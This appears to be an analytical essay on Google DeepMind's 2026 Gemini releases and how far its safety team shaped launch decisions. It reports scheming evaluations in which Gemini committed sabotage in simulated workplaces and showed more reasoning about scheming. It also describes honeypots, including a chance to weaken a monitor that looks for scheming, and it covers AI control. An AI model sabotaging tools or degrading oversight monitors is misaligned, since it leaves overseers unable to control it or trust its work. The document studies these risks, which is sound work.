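Google released Gemini models more and more often in 2026. In February, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) introduced what was then its most advanced model for complex tasks. A series of smaller Flash models followed. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists the date each card was published or last updated, gives May 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, July 21 for 3.6 Flash, August 13 for 3.7 Flash and September 2 for 3.8 Flash.

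If those dates are close to the launches, the last two gaps were about three weeks each. No team could repeat a study with 610 people, a laboratory trial and months of outside testing for every version. Google's rules allow for this by not requiring a full assessment of every version. But with releases this close together, a researcher who asks for another month of testing may be asking Google to skip a version.

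ASAT's newer evaluations partly address this, because automated tests are easy to repeat. They also test whether the model commits sabotage when given an opportunity, whereas the stealth tests tell it to pursue a devious goal and measure only whether it can.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes two methods. The first, Gram (Gauging Realistic Agentic Misbehavior), automatically tests a model for misbehavior in simulated workplaces. When the model misbehaves, an investigator agent changes details of the situation to find out why. In these tests, Gemini committed less sabotage when the researchers removed phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" and "sandboxed environment" from the instructions. Those phrases may make the situation sound like a story about a dangerous AI, so some of the sabotage could be role-play. That is only partly reassuring, because a company might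 easily use similar words when it sets up a real agent.

The second method uses honeypots, which are tempting opportunities that the researchers watch. They built these from code that Google DeepMind uses for alignment research. In some tests, a model reviews a series of changes to a safety tool, fixes mistakes and suggests improvements. In others, it works as a coding agent and adds a feature. The model has a chance to damage the tool while appearing to do its job, but the researchers don't plant any flaws. One test involves an upgrade to a monitor that looks for scheming, and a scheming model would have an obvious reason to make that monitor worse.

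Realistic tests like these suit decisions about using Gemini inside Google, where Shah thinks misalignment is most dangerous. But if a model commits no sabotage in 300 runs, its true rate of sabotage could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, agents that do 10,000 tasks a day could commit about 100 acts of sabotage daily, unless other safeguards stopped them.

The researchers also found more reasoning about scheming in Gemini 3.1 than in Gemini 3.0 or 2.5. A reader of the post asked whether the newer model was worse aligned or just better at recognizing an opportunity to scheme. The answer matters because Google's post-training team should look for the cause if the model is worse aligned, but the tests may need to be subtler if it has only become more observant.

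There is no public sign that Gram or the honeypots delayed or changed a launch. They could have influenced Gemini's later training, or decisions about which internal permissions to give an agent, without being mentioned in any account of a release.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's next major model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30, 2026. He presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense that would be "rolling out soon". Google said the same day that it would keep its most powerful model from the public for now, according to an AFP story in Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

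Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first users of Gemini 4 Argon were trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use around the world. Criminals could presumably use the model to find such flaws too. Early access let defenders look for flaws and repair them before attackers had the same tool.

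Google restricted who could use Argon, but approved users faced fewer safeguards than the public normally would, because security specialists have to ask for things that a misuse detector should normally block. Google was therefore relying more on its judgment of the users than on filters or refusals, and a dishonest employee at one of the chosen organizations could have done considerable damage.

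This is the strongest example in the record of safety affecting a release, because Google had a finished product to sell and held it back from most customers. But other factors could have contributed to the decision. IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) mentioned further performance testing as well as safety testing, so the model may not have been fully ready for hundreds of millions of people. The restriction was also good advertising for a model that Google was promoting for cyber defense.

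Politics may have played a part too. In *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, גינזבורג (2026) noted that the launch came two days after President Trump gathered AI industry leaders to sign a joint safety agreement. Google could hardly have set up an access program in two days, but its executives presumably knew about the agreement beforehand, and an unrestricted launch that week would have looked bad.

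No public account appears to credit ASAT with the restriction, or to name anyone who recommended it. The danger was mainly misuse in cyberattacks, a risk that several teams at Google work on. It is quite possible that ASAT members argued for a limited release, or that they didn't need to.

The restriction also did little to reduce the risk ASAT cares about most, a misaligned agent inside Google. Limiting the model's internal permissions or monitoring its work would help with that, but neither would appear in a launch announcement.

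### The Argon safety report

On October 13, two weeks after Kavukcuoglu introduced the model, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explained Google's approach to the model's safety. Anca Dragan's name on the post suggests that she was still closely involved in safety after moving to post-training, at least as one of its public representatives.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, and its contents are much closer to ASAT's research than those of the earlier reports. It has a section on AI control, which means monitoring for and preventing harmful actions by AI agents. About 30 pages cover loss of control and alignment, whereas the Gemini 3 Pro report had only a few pages on misalignment. The alignment assessment covers cheating, overreach and specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the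 wording of a task but not its purpose.

The rule change also mattered. The report includes an assessment of the tracked level for loss of control, and under version 3.1 of the framework, a bad result could formally require Google to judge the risk before releasing the model.

The report found that AI was automating some parts of Google's AI research, with people still involved, but wasn't significantly accelerating the research from end to end. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that Google's internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

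These findings matter for a launch because a model that substantially speeds up AI research reaches a CCL. ASAT members may have influenced how Google judged whether progress was speeding up, since the company may have used the index they developed with Epoch, or something based on it.

Kavukcuoglu later gave a rather different impression. In an interview published on November 29, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true, since AI can help a lot with parts of the work without speeding up overall progress much, and the lab may have changed in the weeks between them. But the distinction now affects which safety rules apply, and Kavukcuoglu, who has to deliver the models, described the trend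 more enthusiastically than the risk assessors did.

### Advice that leaves no trace

If ASAT had recommended keeping Argon from the public for three months and Google had agreed only to a shorter delay, the September 30 announcement could have been exactly the same. Outsiders would have praised Google for its caution, even though it had rejected most of what the researchers wanted.

A refusal is even harder to see when a model launches normally. If ASAT advised against releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and an executive overruled the team, Google could still truthfully write in the report that it had reviewed and approved the launch, just as it could if nobody at ASAT had objected. A smooth launch wouldn't prove the advice wrong either, because a 1 in 50 chance of disaster is worth taking seriously even though nothing would happen 49 times out of 50.

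Outsiders can see when a launch is late, but it is hard to infer ASAT's influence from that. In a hypothetical case where ordinary engineering problems delay 30% of Gemini launches and ASAT independently recommends delaying 10%, 30% of launches would be late if Google always rejected ASAT's recommendations and 37% if it always followed them. The increase is only 7 points because some of the launches ASAT wanted to delay would have been late anyway. An outsider would need to watch a few hundred launches to tell the two situations apart reliably, even though ASAT has no power over releases in the first and a complete veto in the second.

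Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines by August 2026, and Google DeepMind's list of model cards, which runs to November 5, doesn't include one for it. Google seems to have moved on to Argon without releasing it. Press reports described stalled models and exhausted staff, so poor performance is the most likely reason it wasn't released. But the public record would look much the same if a safety evaluation had contributed.

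The people who know about rejected advice are bound by confidentiality, and a researcher who publicizes one lost argument may find it harder to win the next. Turner's account of the Pentagon contract exists only because he resigned. If an ASAT member were overruled about a Gemini launch but stayed because the decision seemed wrong but tolerable, outsiders would have no evidence of the disagreement.
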